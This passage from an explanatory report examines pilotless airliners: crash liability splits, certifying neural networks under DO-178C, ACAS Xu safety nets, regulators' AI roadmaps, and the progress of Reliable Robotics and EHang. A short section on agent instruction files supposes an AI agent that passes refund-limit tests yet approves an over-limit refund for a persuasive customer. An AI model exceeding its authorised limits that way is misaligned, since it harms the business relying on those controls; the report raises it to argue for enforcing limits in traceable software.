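If the manufacturer and the airline are both at fault, they divide the cost by agreement or in court. Pilots' mistakes matter at this stage because an employer is normally responsible for its employees' negligence. A manufacturer that can show pilot error therefore moves part of the cost to the airline, and the pilots themselves rarely pay.

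### The same crash with and without a crew

Imagine an international flight with 150 passengers. A badly maintained sensor fails, the flight software wrongly lowers the nose, and the pilots respond incorrectly. Everyone dies, and the passengers' families are owed an average of $4 million per passenger, or $600 million in total. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the blame to the design, 30% to the pilots and 10% to the airline's maintenance.

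If the same sensor and software failures happened on an aircraft without pilots, an automated system would have to recover it. If that system failed to do so and the manufacturer had supplied it too, the manufacturer would also take on the pilots' share of the liability.

| Share of the bill | With a crew | Without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, for the design | $360 million | $540 million |
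| Airline, for its pilots | $180 million | None |
| Airline, for maintenance | $60 million | $60 million |

The families receive $600 million either way. The airline still owes them about $30 million of that regardless of fault, and since its maintenance was negligent, it can't use the convention's defence to avoid paying the rest. It can then try to recover the manufacturer's share. The manufacturer's bill rises by half, so its total costs from crashes like this one would stay the same only if such crashes became a third less common.

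In the kind of crash now caused entirely by pilot error, replacing the pilots with automation could raise the manufacturer's share of the damages from nothing to all of them. However, the companies could agree on a different split. Aircraft sales contracts already limit what an airline can claim from the manufacturer, and an airline that wanted to save on pilots might agree to carry more of the risk. The airline would also be liable for mistakes by its own staff if they supervised the flight from the ground. It is less clear whether it would be liable for the negligence of a company that supplied an automated pilot as a service, because that depends on whether the company would count as the airline's agent under the convention.

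### Does liability keep pilots in the cockpit?

Liability has helped drive manufacturers out of a market before. US companies delivered about 17,800 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many of them over decades-old aircraft, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production soon afterwards. Recession and a glut of used aircraft also hurt sales, but Cessna's decisions suggest that lawsuits contributed to the decline.

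A manufacturer of pilotless airliners would also have to worry that a design fault, unlike one tired pilot's mistake, is present in every aircraft of the type. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in similar ways within five months, and regulators then grounded the whole fleet. By January 2020 Boeing expected to pay airlines $8.3 billion in compensation for grounded and undelivered aircraft. At $4 million for each person killed, the families' claims would have come to about $1.4 billion.

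But the MAX had pilots, and they did not protect Boeing from any of this. Although US investigators thought the Ethiopian crew could have saved the aircraft, Boeing took full responsibility in court. Keeping pilots aboard gives a manufacturer someone to share the blame with, but it does little to protect the manufacturer from liability for a serious design fault.

The expected cost per flight is also small. At $4 million for each of the 394 people killed on 2025's 38.7 million flights, compensation would average

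394 × $4 million ÷ 38.7 million ≈ $40 per flight.

Even if every death cost $36 million, the average of the three jury awards, the figure would be about $360. Two pilots at a large US airline together earn more than that on a two-hour flight. If an automated airliner were as safe as today's, its manufacturer could therefore pay for every death and include the cost in the plane's price, and the airline would still save money. In countries where pilots earn much less, the saving would be smaller and might disappear if awards were that high.

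The calculation depends on knowing the accident rate. If the automation were ten times as dangerous as today's crews, the two figures would be $400 and $3,600 per flight, and no practical amount of testing could rule that out before the aircraft entered service. Insurers would have to charge for the uncertainty or limit their cover. They can also withdraw cover when a risk suddenly looks much larger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they were cutting cover for acts of war and terrorism, and governments had to provide that cover to keep aircraft flying.

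No insurer has yet had to set a premium for a large pilotless airliner in passenger service. Analysts at UBS, a bank, predicted in 2017 that pilotless flight would lower airlines' premiums. They reasoned that human error contributes to most accidents, but this ignores the accidents that pilots prevent.

Legal scholars disagree about how well existing law would cope. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a study of the history of autopilots by Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang, argues that blame tended to stay with pilots even as machines took over more of the flying. If this is right, manufacturers have benefited from having pilots aboard and would lose that benefit without them.

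Most of the other legal work concerns cars. Mark Geistfeld argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that a manufacturer should not usually be liable when a properly working vehicle crashes, if it had tested the system adequately and warned buyers of the remaining risk. In 2019 Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed instead that manufacturers of highly automated cars should pay for all injuries the cars cause, without anyone having to prove a defect. A manufacturer would need good evidence of safety under both approaches, to limit its liability under Geistfeld's and to work out what to charge under Abraham and Rabin's.

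Liability therefore seems more likely to delay pilotless airliners than to prevent them. It raises the financial risk of selling an aircraft without strong evidence that it is safe, especially for the first company to sell a pilotless airliner, which would have no service record to show an insurer. Garmin accepted a similar risk with Autoland, but only for emergencies in light aircraft, where a crash would kill a few people.

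## Certifying software that learns from data

Insurers and regulators would want evidence that an automated pilot is safe, and test flights alone cannot provide it. For ordinary software, regulators accept a controlled development process as part of the evidence. An automated pilot, however, would have to recognise runways, spot other aircraft and understand air traffic controllers. Nobody can write complete rules for such tasks, so engineers use software that learns from examples, but such software doesn't fit the usual development process.

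### From requirement to code

The usual certification process follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software that both the FAA and EASA accept. It has five levels, based on the consequences of a failure. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence, and people who didn't write the software must do more of the checking.

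Engineers must be able to trace each requirement down to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back up to a requirement. The revised MCAS on the 737 MAX, for example, turns off if its two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A simplified chain for that rule might look like this.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | MCAS must not act when the two sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees |
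| High-level software requirement | Compare the two readings continually and turn MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Low-level software requirement | Subtract one reading from the other, ignore the sign, and set "MCAS on" to false if the result exceeds 5.5 |
| Code | `if (fabs(left - right) > 5.5) mcas_on = false;` |
| Tests | MCAS stays on at differences of 5.4 and 5.5 degrees and turns off at 5.6, whichever sensor reads higher |

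Suppose a programmer adds a line that also turns MCAS off at low speed, though no requirement calls for it. Reviewers would treat the line as extraneous code, which counts against approval even if it works correctly, as Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. This is because engineers base the safety analysis on the requirements, so nobody has considered what the line might do in flight.

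Engineers also record which parts of the code run during the tests. If no test used a difference above 5.5 degrees, the instruction that turns MCAS off would never run, and engineers could see from the record that it was untested.

Tracing code to its requirements can't show that the requirements are sensible. Boeing meant the original MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, so code that did that would have passed the tracing check.

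### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start out more or less random. During training, a program adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs match a large set of examples.

Suppose engineers trained a network to make the MCAS decision from thousands of pairs of sensor readings, each labelled "on" or "off". The code that runs the network would be short and easy to trace, but it would only multiply and add. The decision would depend on the network's weights, and the 5.5-degree threshold would not appear among them. The network might switch at 5.4 degrees for some readings and 5.7 for others. To fix such an error, engineers would have to retrain the network rather than edit one line of code, and retraining might change its answers for other readings.

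Networks are useful for tasks that can't be reduced to a simple rule, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Even the requirement for that task is hard to write, because it would have to define what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather.

Coverage, the record of which code has run during testing, also stops being useful for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all want to sell machine learning systems. But regulators agree about the problem, and the FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that traditional design assurance is not enough.

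A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input. Chatbots vary their answers mainly because their developers add a random choice between likely words. Even without that randomness, which people often blame for the difficulty of certifying networks, engineers could not trace a network's answers to requirements.

### Compressing the tables of ACAS Xu

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in a collision-warning system. Airliners already carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, but it often gives false alerts. ACAS X is meant to replace it, and the version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also recommend turns.

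The designers of ACAS X had a computer score each possible instruction for each situation in advance, rather than writing rules for each kind of encounter. The scores depend on the other aircraft's position, direction and speed, and are stored in enormous tables. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the instruction with the highest score.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it needed at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer may have half a gigabyte. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables. The networks need far less memory, but their answers sometimes differ from the tables', and a wrong answer could turn one aircraft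 towards another.

One way to look for such errors is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check every input in a range at once. It can work on these networks because each neuron just adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A solver can treat these as two cases for each neuron and search for a combination that would break a safety rule. If no combination does, the rule holds for every input in the range.

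Researchers used Reluplex, the first solver designed for this purpose, to prove properties from a list of ten on early ACAS Xu networks. A typical property might be that the network never reports the way clear when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Such proofs are difficult because each neuron can be on or off, so the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

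These proofs cover selected rules in limited regions. They do not show that a network agrees with the table everywhere, and a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation none of them describes. The table may also be wrong. Zietsman notes that its calculations assume perfect sensors and limits on how sharply other aircraft manoeuvre. A network that reproduced the table exactly would depend on the same assumptions.

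### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues at the German research centre DLR take a more direct approach, called a safety net. They run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system first checks for a stored answer to the current situation and uses the network's answer only if there is none.

They tested this on two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The table gives sizes in MiB (slightly over a million bytes each). The number of exceptions follows from the network's accuracy. The researchers did not make the comparison in the last row.

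| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network gives the right answer | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions to store | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of networks plus exceptions | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Size of a plain list of answers, one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

With the exceptions stored, both systems give the right answer in every listed situation, which no test on a sample could show. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a longer list of exceptions. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a network might do on inputs it hasn't seen, but for large networks the usual statistical limits are too loose to be useful. A safety net avoids this problem because there are no unseen entries.

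The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4-gigabyte table, but that table covers many more situations than their simplified systems do. As the last row shows, a plain list of the right answers would take less space than either safety net. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list. The full ACAS Xu would have roughly 1.2 billion situations in each part of its table, so a plain list would no longer fit and a network might be worth having. The researchers expect a safety net for the full system to be considerably larger than theirs, but the number of exceptions it would need is unknown.

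The guarantee also covers only the listed situations, but real aircraft encounter situations in between. The system for turns lists 41 bearings for the other aircraft, 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, and rounds any other bearing to the nearest one. An earlier safety net had proofs that covered continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

The biggest limitation is that a safety net needs a complete table of right answers. Here that table already exists and the network only compresses it, but nobody has one covering every possible runway image or every sentence a controller might say.

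### Bounding a network without a table

Engineers can still use simple, checked software to limit what a network can do. Suppose a network finds the runway with a camera. An ordinary program could compare the result with the aircraft's satellite navigation position and abandon the landing if the two disagree by more than a few metres. Engineers can trace and test that program under DO-178C, but not the network.

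This only works if someone can define an unsafe output and there is a safe alternative. Abandoning a landing at 500 feet is usually safe, but it may not be if an engine is on fire or the fuel is nearly gone. The check is also cruder than the network, because a check that was just as capable would make the network unnecessary. It could detect that the network had misplaced the runway, but it might miss a truck parked there.

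Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a learned component's assurance level to be lowered simply because the component is part of a larger system. In the applications closest to approval, much of the job of limiting the effects of its errors still falls to a pilot, who can ignore bad advice.

### The regulators' staged approach

EASA began with general guidance. It sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems work with a person and may take decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the person may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

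EASA's guidance adds a second process, learning assurance, to the normal one. Developers must document where the training data came from, show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will work, and test the network on separate data. They must then show that the network performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the machines used for training. EASA will initially accept only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes levels A and B.

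In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, partly to meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

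Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, a 2024 survey, described it as expected by the end of 2025.

EASA released a draft in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). In its roadmap, EASA foresees fully autonomous airliners around 2050, according to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024).

The FAA started from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, sets out seven principles but gives no dates. It tells developers to use existing rules where they work, begin with low-risk uses, and hold designers accountable rather than treat the AI as a person. It also separates "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. The FAA will approve learned systems first, and developers must provide evidence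 of safety for each update.

An early test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA and Collins agreed in an issue paper on what evidence would be enough for certification, whereas the FAA never wrote an issue paper for MCAS. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, and the pilot can reject it. The project shows that a neural network can fit within existing rules, but it is weak evidence that an unsupervised one could.

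### The missing standard

Both regulators want a common standard to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The standard is still unpublished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the committee as working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

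According to the slides, the first edition will leave out:

- software at levels A and B, whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous
- systems that go on learning in service
- any training method other than supervised learning, in which the examples come with the right answers
- information security and human factors, which other documents will cover

An automated pilot would need level A, so there will be no way to certify one under the standard even after the standard is published. Most of today's AI agents would also fall outside the standard, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

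The committee could extend the limits later, and it already plans a second edition that covers more training methods. But EASA worries that even the first edition will arrive too late to support its new rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and doesn't sufficiently address how the finished network performs. The agency wants measurements such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. That is reasonable, but the 3/T rule again limits what measurement can show about the rarest and most serious failures.

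### Applying the rules to an agent's instructions

Zietsman, of Nuphirho Research, accepts that AI agents cannot meet DO-178C but argues that their written instructions could satisfy some of its principles. These instructions include the system prompt, which a developer gives a model before any user's request, and files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. The instructions are fixed, unlike the agent's behaviour, and people can check them before use.

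Under this proposal, each instruction would need a way to check whether the agent followed it. "Review outputs before accepting them" would not be enough, because it doesn't specify what to look for or what to do about a bad result. The document would also have to state when it expires. Zietsman borrows this idea from DO-330, the standard for tools used to develop or check airborne software. If such a tool moves to a new environment, its approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the change makes no difference.

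Zietsman scored 34 real instruction files and found that none specified when it should be reviewed or replaced. The scores come from PromptQ, a framework that Zietsman designed and promotes, and Zietsman acknowledges in the paper that this is circular. The share of files below the pass mark rose from 37% on an earlier version with five criteria to 94% on the current version with seven. The current version raised the pass mark by one point and added two criteria worth a point each, but every file scored zero on one of them, so the failure rate could not fall. No one has yet shown that files with low scores lead to more failures.

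The case for expiry doesn't depend on those scores. Developers often replace the model behind an agent, and instructions that worked with the old model may not work with the new one. A rule to retest the instructions after each model change would take little effort to follow and be easy to audit.

The case for tracing is weaker, as Zietsman concedes, because a clear instruction doesn't ensure that the agent obeys it. Suppose an agent's instructions forbid refunds above $500 without a manager's approval. Developers can link that sentence to tests at $499, $500 and $501, just as engineers did for the 5.5-degree rule. But in the MCAS example, anyone can read the code and see that it treats all other values the same way. The agent might pass all three tests and still approve a larger refund for a customer with a persuasive story. Even 300 varied tests without a failure would show only that it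 probably breaks the rule less than 1% of the time. It would be safer to put the limit in the payment software, which can block a larger refund whatever the agent requests. Engineers can trace and test that software in the ordinary way.

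## Pilotless aircraft in the United States and China

Two companies have come close to regular service with pilotless aircraft, even though regulators have not finished a standard for learned software. Reliable Robotics, in California, has automated a small cargo plane that the FAA first certified in the 1980s, but the automation is not yet certified. EHang, in Guangzhou, China, has a full set of certificates for a two-seat passenger aircraft with no pilot but is still waiting for permission to sell tickets to the public.

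### Automating a Cessna Caravan

The Cessna Caravan is a single-engine turboprop that carries about 3,000 pounds of cargo, often between a small town and a delivery company's hub. It normally flies with one pilot. Reliable's system controls the aircraft from gate to gate, including taxiing, takeoff and landing. A remote pilot supervises from a control room and talks to air traffic controllers.

The remote pilot depends on a data link, so the aircraft has to be able to finish the flight if the link fails. It also needs another way to spot nearby traffic, because nobody is on board to look out of the window. Detect-and-avoid equipment uses sensors to spot other aircraft and software to steer clear of them. Reliable tested its version earlier in 2026, according to *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026).

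In November 2023 Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody on board for about 12 minutes from Hollister, a small airport in California. In October 2026 it demonstrated the system at Albuquerque's main airport, which is much busier, with the remote pilot about 900 miles away in Mountain View, California. Ryan notes that the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot, who takes over only if needed, was on board, but AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that there was one.

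Reliable is seeking a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft, so the FAA does not have to reassess the Caravan's wings or engine. In June 2023 the FAA accepted the company's certification plan for its navigation and automatic flight systems. Reliable says the plan relies on existing rules and asks for no exemptions. The FAA's acceptance settled which rules apply and how the company will try to show that it meets them. The FAA has not yet found that Reliable meets those rules, and the company would also need operating approval before it could carry customers' cargo with nobody aboard.

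The plan should be easier to carry out than one for an airliner. For aircraft of the Caravan's size, FAA guidance limits each type of catastrophic failure to about one in 100 million flight hours, ten times the rate allowed for an airliner. Most of the flight also needs no neural network. Engineers can write ordinary, traceable software to follow a taxi route or land by satellite navigation, and radar can detect other aircraft without machine learning.

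### Why small cargo aircraft come first

A cargo plane with nobody aboard can still hit people on the ground or another aircraft, but a crash usually endangers far fewer people than an airliner crash would. A regulator can therefore accept more uncertainty about its failure rate.

Replacing the pilot also saves more relative to the load. Suppose, for illustration, that a Caravan pilot costs $100 an hour and the two pilots of a large freighter cost $600 an hour together. The freighter carries about 225,000 pounds. For each thousand pounds of cargo, the pilots then cost

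$100 ÷ 3 ≈ $33 an hour in the Caravan, and $600 ÷ 225 ≈ $2.70 an hour in the freighter.

The Caravan is also slower, so the difference per mile is greater still.

Moving the pilot to the ground doesn't by itself remove this cost. It mainly saves waiting time, because a pilot who flies a load out in the morning may have nothing to do until the return flight in the evening. A remote pilot could supervise other aircraft in between. To save much more, one person would have to supervise several aircraft at once. Reliable's own airline plans to start with cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

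Joby Aviation, an air taxi developer, also has an automated Caravan, which it acquired when it bought Xwing. In September 2026 Joby flew it from coast to coast while an operator on the ground monitored it. Joby says the safety pilot in the cockpit made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing, which takes a Caravan roughly 15 hours in the air. By the 3/T rule, 15 hours without an intervention would show only that the aircraft probably needs fewer than one every five hours. Joby's claim also doesn't rule out commands from the ground.

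Elroy Air has gone further in one respect, because its cargo aircraft has no cockpit. The hybrid-electric Chaparral takes off vertically, and in late August 2026 the helicopter operator Bristow flew it on logistics demonstrations in Louisiana. Merlin, a Boston company, is fitting automation to existing aircraft and has sought certification first in New Zealand. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, has chosen the hardest combination, a new type of aircraft that would carry four passengers with no pilot aboard.

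### Flying missions before certification

US rules normally stop companies from carrying people or cargo for payment in experimental aircraft. A presidential order in June 2025 created the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which gives some companies a way to start before their aircraft have type certificates. An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. State and local governments work with manufacturers and operators to fly real missions, and the FAA plans to use what it learns to write new rules.

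The US government chose eight projects in March 2026, and they now span 28 states. Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, says they are part of a three-year programme that could allow commercial services such as regional cargo flights before certification.

Despite its name, the programme includes aircraft that aren't eVTOLs. Its first missions, in July, used two of Beta Technologies' electric airplanes, which need a runway, to relay a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Only three of the manufacturers, Reliable, Joby and Elroy Air, are using the programme to test autonomous flight. Elroy Air's flights in Louisiana in August were the first under the programme with nobody on board.

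Such missions can expose problems that a company's own test flights might miss, such as difficulties controllers have with an aircraft whose pilot is in another state. They can't show how often rare failures happen, so the FAA will still need the kind of analysis in Reliable's certification plan.

### Air taxis are late even with pilots

Air taxis have repeatedly missed their launch dates, which can look like evidence that autonomy is difficult. According to AIN, Uber's air taxi division expected services to begin in 2023. Joby took over the division in 2021 and aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and then 2026. As of December 2026, no eVTOL has an FAA type certificate.

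But most of these air taxis, including Joby's, are designed to carry a pilot, so removing the pilot did not cause their delays. Their makers have to certify new batteries, electric motors and controls for an aircraft that rises like a helicopter and then flies on a wing. The FAA also had to decide which rules applied. In 2022 it switched from treating these aircraft as small airplanes to treating them as a special class, and it did not finish the rules for training their pilots until October 2024.

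| Aircraft | New type of aircraft | Pilot aboard in planned service | Approval in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joby's air taxi | Yes | Yes | No type certificate |
| Reliable's Caravan | No | No | Basic aircraft certified, automation not certified |
| Elroy Air's Chaparral | Yes | No | No type certificate |
| Wisk's air taxi | Yes | No | No type certificate |

The Caravan is the best guide to how long it takes to certify autonomy alone, because the aircraft itself is a decades-old design. Its automation has not been certified in the three years since it flew with no one on board. That is a long time for a start-up but short compared with the 22 years automatic landing took to win approval for thick fog. Money and company priorities also affect how fast certification moves, so the whole delay can't be attributed to the FAA's requirements.

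### How the EH216-S flies

EHang's EH216-S looks like a large drone with a cabin for two. Sixteen electric rotors lift it straight up, and it steers by changing their speeds. The passengers have no flight controls. Before each flight, staff choose a fixed route and check the weather and the aircraft. The aircraft then flies the route by itself while a ground crew monitors it over a mobile data link and can order it to land. Its batteries limit its range to roughly 30 kilometres.

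A sightseeing flight lasting a few minutes does not require most of the decisions that occupy an airline crew. Staff can see nearly all the weather before take-off, and nobody has to compare distant airports for a diversion. Someone on the ground still decides whether to fly. The operating domain has begun to widen. EHang (2026) told investors in August that a first route between two different points had entered internal trials in Guangzhou.

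*Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, a 2026 article by 闫, cites an EHang executive who says the aircraft can keep flying safely after some of its rotors fail. But faults in the flight software or the power supply could affect many rotors at once. An aircraft with small rotors and no wings also can't glide if it loses all power. A Caravan can glide, but without a pilot its automation would have to find somewhere to land.

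### Four certificates and nearly 100,000 flights

In January 2021, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) accepted EHang's application for a type certificate for the EH216-S, a passenger aircraft with no pilot. The CAAC's existing rules did not fit such an aircraft, so it published special conditions for the EH216-S a year later. EHang then received four certificates.

| Certificate | What it covers | Date |
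|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets the safety rules | October 2023 |
| Standard airworthiness certificate | An individual aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly | December 2023 |
| Production certificate | The factory can build aircraft to the approved design | April 2024 |
| Operating certificate | A company may carry people commercially | March 2025 |

The operating certificates went to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a joint venture, now called Hey Airlines, in the eastern Chinese city of Hefei.

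These approvals show that at least one regulator will certify a passenger aircraft without a pilot. China issued the EH216-S's type certificate in under three years, while Joby's piloted air taxi, which entered certification earlier, still lacks one. This doesn't show that autonomy is easy to certify, because the EH216-S is much simpler and has a far shorter range, and Chinese regulators may also have asked for less evidence.

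EHang counts nearly 100,000 safe flights by the EH216 series in 23 countries. If none of them had a fatal accident, the 3/T rule gives

3 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in about 33,000

as the highest likely rate per flight. The airlines' recent rate is one per 5.6 million flights, so EHang's record is consistent with a risk about 170 times as high. The true risk could be much lower, but the flights cannot establish that.

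The total also mixes different versions of the aircraft and includes flights without passengers. The 5,000 or so passenger flights in Hefei that 闫 reports are more relevant. With no accidents among them, the upper limit on the accident rate is still about one in 1,700 flights. As with an airliner, the case for safety has to come mostly from analysis of the design.

### The missed launch dates

The start of public service in China has also been delayed repeatedly. In August 2025, EHang expected service to begin within the year (HeliHub, *EHang Reports Q2 2025 Unaudited Financial Results*, 2025). EHang (2026) said in its annual results on 12 March 2026 that ticketed sightseeing flights would start that month at its Guangzhou headquarters and in Luogang Park in Hefei.

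A reporter who visited the Hefei site on 14 July found no public ticket sales, according to 凤凰网安徽's *亿航智能裁员风波背后* (2026), a reprint of an article from China's *National Business Daily*. Staff confirmed this, and trial flights carried only employees and invited guests. EHang told the newspaper it was working with the CAAC to meet the regulator's additional operating and safety requirements, which it did not specify.

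One possible gap was in the training of ground crew. In March EHang said that the CAAC had just authorised more ground crew, but that the company and the regulator were still developing a training standard for them. China had certified the aircraft and licensed its operators before settling how to train the people who would supervise the flights. EHang didn't give this as the reason for the delay, but an aircraft's type certificate doesn't settle this kind of requirement.

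Then, in late June, a piloted light-sport aircraft crashed. Caixin Global's *EHang Scraps Revenue Target in Wake of Fatal Aircraft Crash* (2026) reports that the fatal accident happened in Beijing and made the authorities more cautious about low-altitude flights. EHang's aircraft was not involved, but the crash still delayed approval in Hefei, EHang's founder, Hu Huazhi, said on an August results call. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), another *National Business Daily* article, reports his remarks and adds that the operators need a final approval before selling tickets to the public, even with all four certificates.

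The crash provides little evidence about whether the EH216-S is safe, and if the pilot made a mistake, the crash could even support the case for automation. But regulators may have had reasons to review the whole sector, since all low-flying aircraft share airspace and need rescue services. An official who approved pilotless sightseeing weeks after a fatal crash would also have faced more blame if anything had gone wrong.

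However, the crash can't explain the whole delay, because EHang had already missed its March date by about three months when it happened. The additional requirements EHang mentioned in July better explain those three months, and the crash better explains at least part of the delay since then.

Because of the uncertainty, EHang on 25 August withdrew its 2026 revenue forecast of 600 million yuan and gave no replacement. Its revenue in the first half of the year was about 104 million yuan. The company said neither demand nor its technology had changed, but demand for tickets is unknown because the public has never been able to buy them.

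### Are tickets on sale?

Some outlets have reported that the service is already open. Moran (2026), in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, wrote on 30 July that sightseeing tickets for pilotless two-seaters were on sale in two Chinese cities. EHang added to the confusion by still calling the EH216-S "now commercially operated" in the standard company description at the end of its August results, although it said in the same document that approval for passenger service was uncertain.

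The visit to Hefei two weeks before Moran's article is stronger evidence, and the company's admission in August confirms it. Later accounts are consistent with this. In September 闫 described commercial operations as still in the future, and Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* refers to an indefinite regulatory delay in China. On 1 December AIN wrote that nobody had bought an eVTOL air taxi ticket in 2026, though its article is mainly about the United States.

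As of December 2026, EHang's aircraft appear to carry people without a pilot in China, under valid certificates, but only on trial flights. Public ticket sales have not begun.

### Sandboxes abroad

EHang has responded by looking for other regulators willing to go first. It relies on regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority lets a company operate in a limited area under close supervision before opening the wider market. The American trial programme is similar, but its aircraft are still waiting for type certificates. EHang already has a Chinese certificate and asks the local authority to validate it instead of certifying the aircraft from scratch.

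When Thailand opened a sandbox in October 2025, EHang predicted that commercial service was months away, according to ASDNews' *EHang Launches AAM Sandbox Initiative in Thailand* (2025). In March 2026 EHang said it was waiting for the Thai regulator's final approval, and in August it still hoped to get an operating certificate by the end of the year. It has also joined a sandbox in Hong Kong. According to Newsgd, it hopes to start sandbox service in Sri Lanka within four months if the aircraft passes the required safety and technical assessments.

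Validation saves time because a small aviation authority may not have the staff to examine a new design from scratch. It could also pass a mistake in the Chinese review from one country to the next. Flights in several countries would add to EHang's record, but the design would get no additional independent check unless each authority examined the most important parts itself.

Even in China, permission to fly depends on more than the aviation regulator. PBS's *Flying taxis are still in development in China* reports that the military controls most of the country's airspace, although it has promised quicker approvals in some places. The article also cites Gary Ng, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, who expects progress towards commercial service around 2030, with tourism and industrial flights before taxis.

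### Two different missing permissions

Reliable still needs a certificate for its automation. The Caravan is a proven aircraft that cargo airlines already use, and the federal programme offers a route to early missions. But the company has yet to convince the FAA that the system can handle failures without a pilot on board. It could do so with better evidence, or with better equipment if testing reveals a weakness.

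EHang has passed that stage, so its delay must have another cause. An invited guest and a paying tourist would fly in the same aircraft on the same route, watched by the same ground crew, so selling tickets would require no new flying ability. But it would mean many more flights carrying members of the public, and a regulator would have to answer for the result.

Cai Mingjun, who runs an organisation promoting Chinese low-altitude aviation abroad, told *National Business Daily* that cautious local trials produce too little operating data to justify looser rules, which keeps the trials small. Cai has an interest in faster approvals, but the arithmetic supports the point.

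For sightseeing flights, helicopters are a fairer comparison than airliners. In the United States, helicopters have a fatal accident roughly once every 150,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that the EH216-S does at least as well, EHang would need about 450,000 hours without a fatal accident, or 2.7 million ten-minute flights. The Hefei operation made about 5,000 flights in 17 months, and at that pace it would need more than 700 years to reach 2.7 million. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each making 15 flights a day, could do it in one year. EHang delivered 431 aircraft of this series in 2024 and 2025, so a fleet of that size is within its reach.

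The passengers on those flights would be taking a risk that nobody had measured. Reliable can reduce that risk by keeping a safety pilot in the Caravan while it gathers experience, but EHang's EH216-S has no controls for a pilot to use. EHang can start with short flights over open ground and add aircraft gradually, but the CAAC has to allow the first paying passengers aboard before the larger record can exist.

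## Robotaxis and public acceptance

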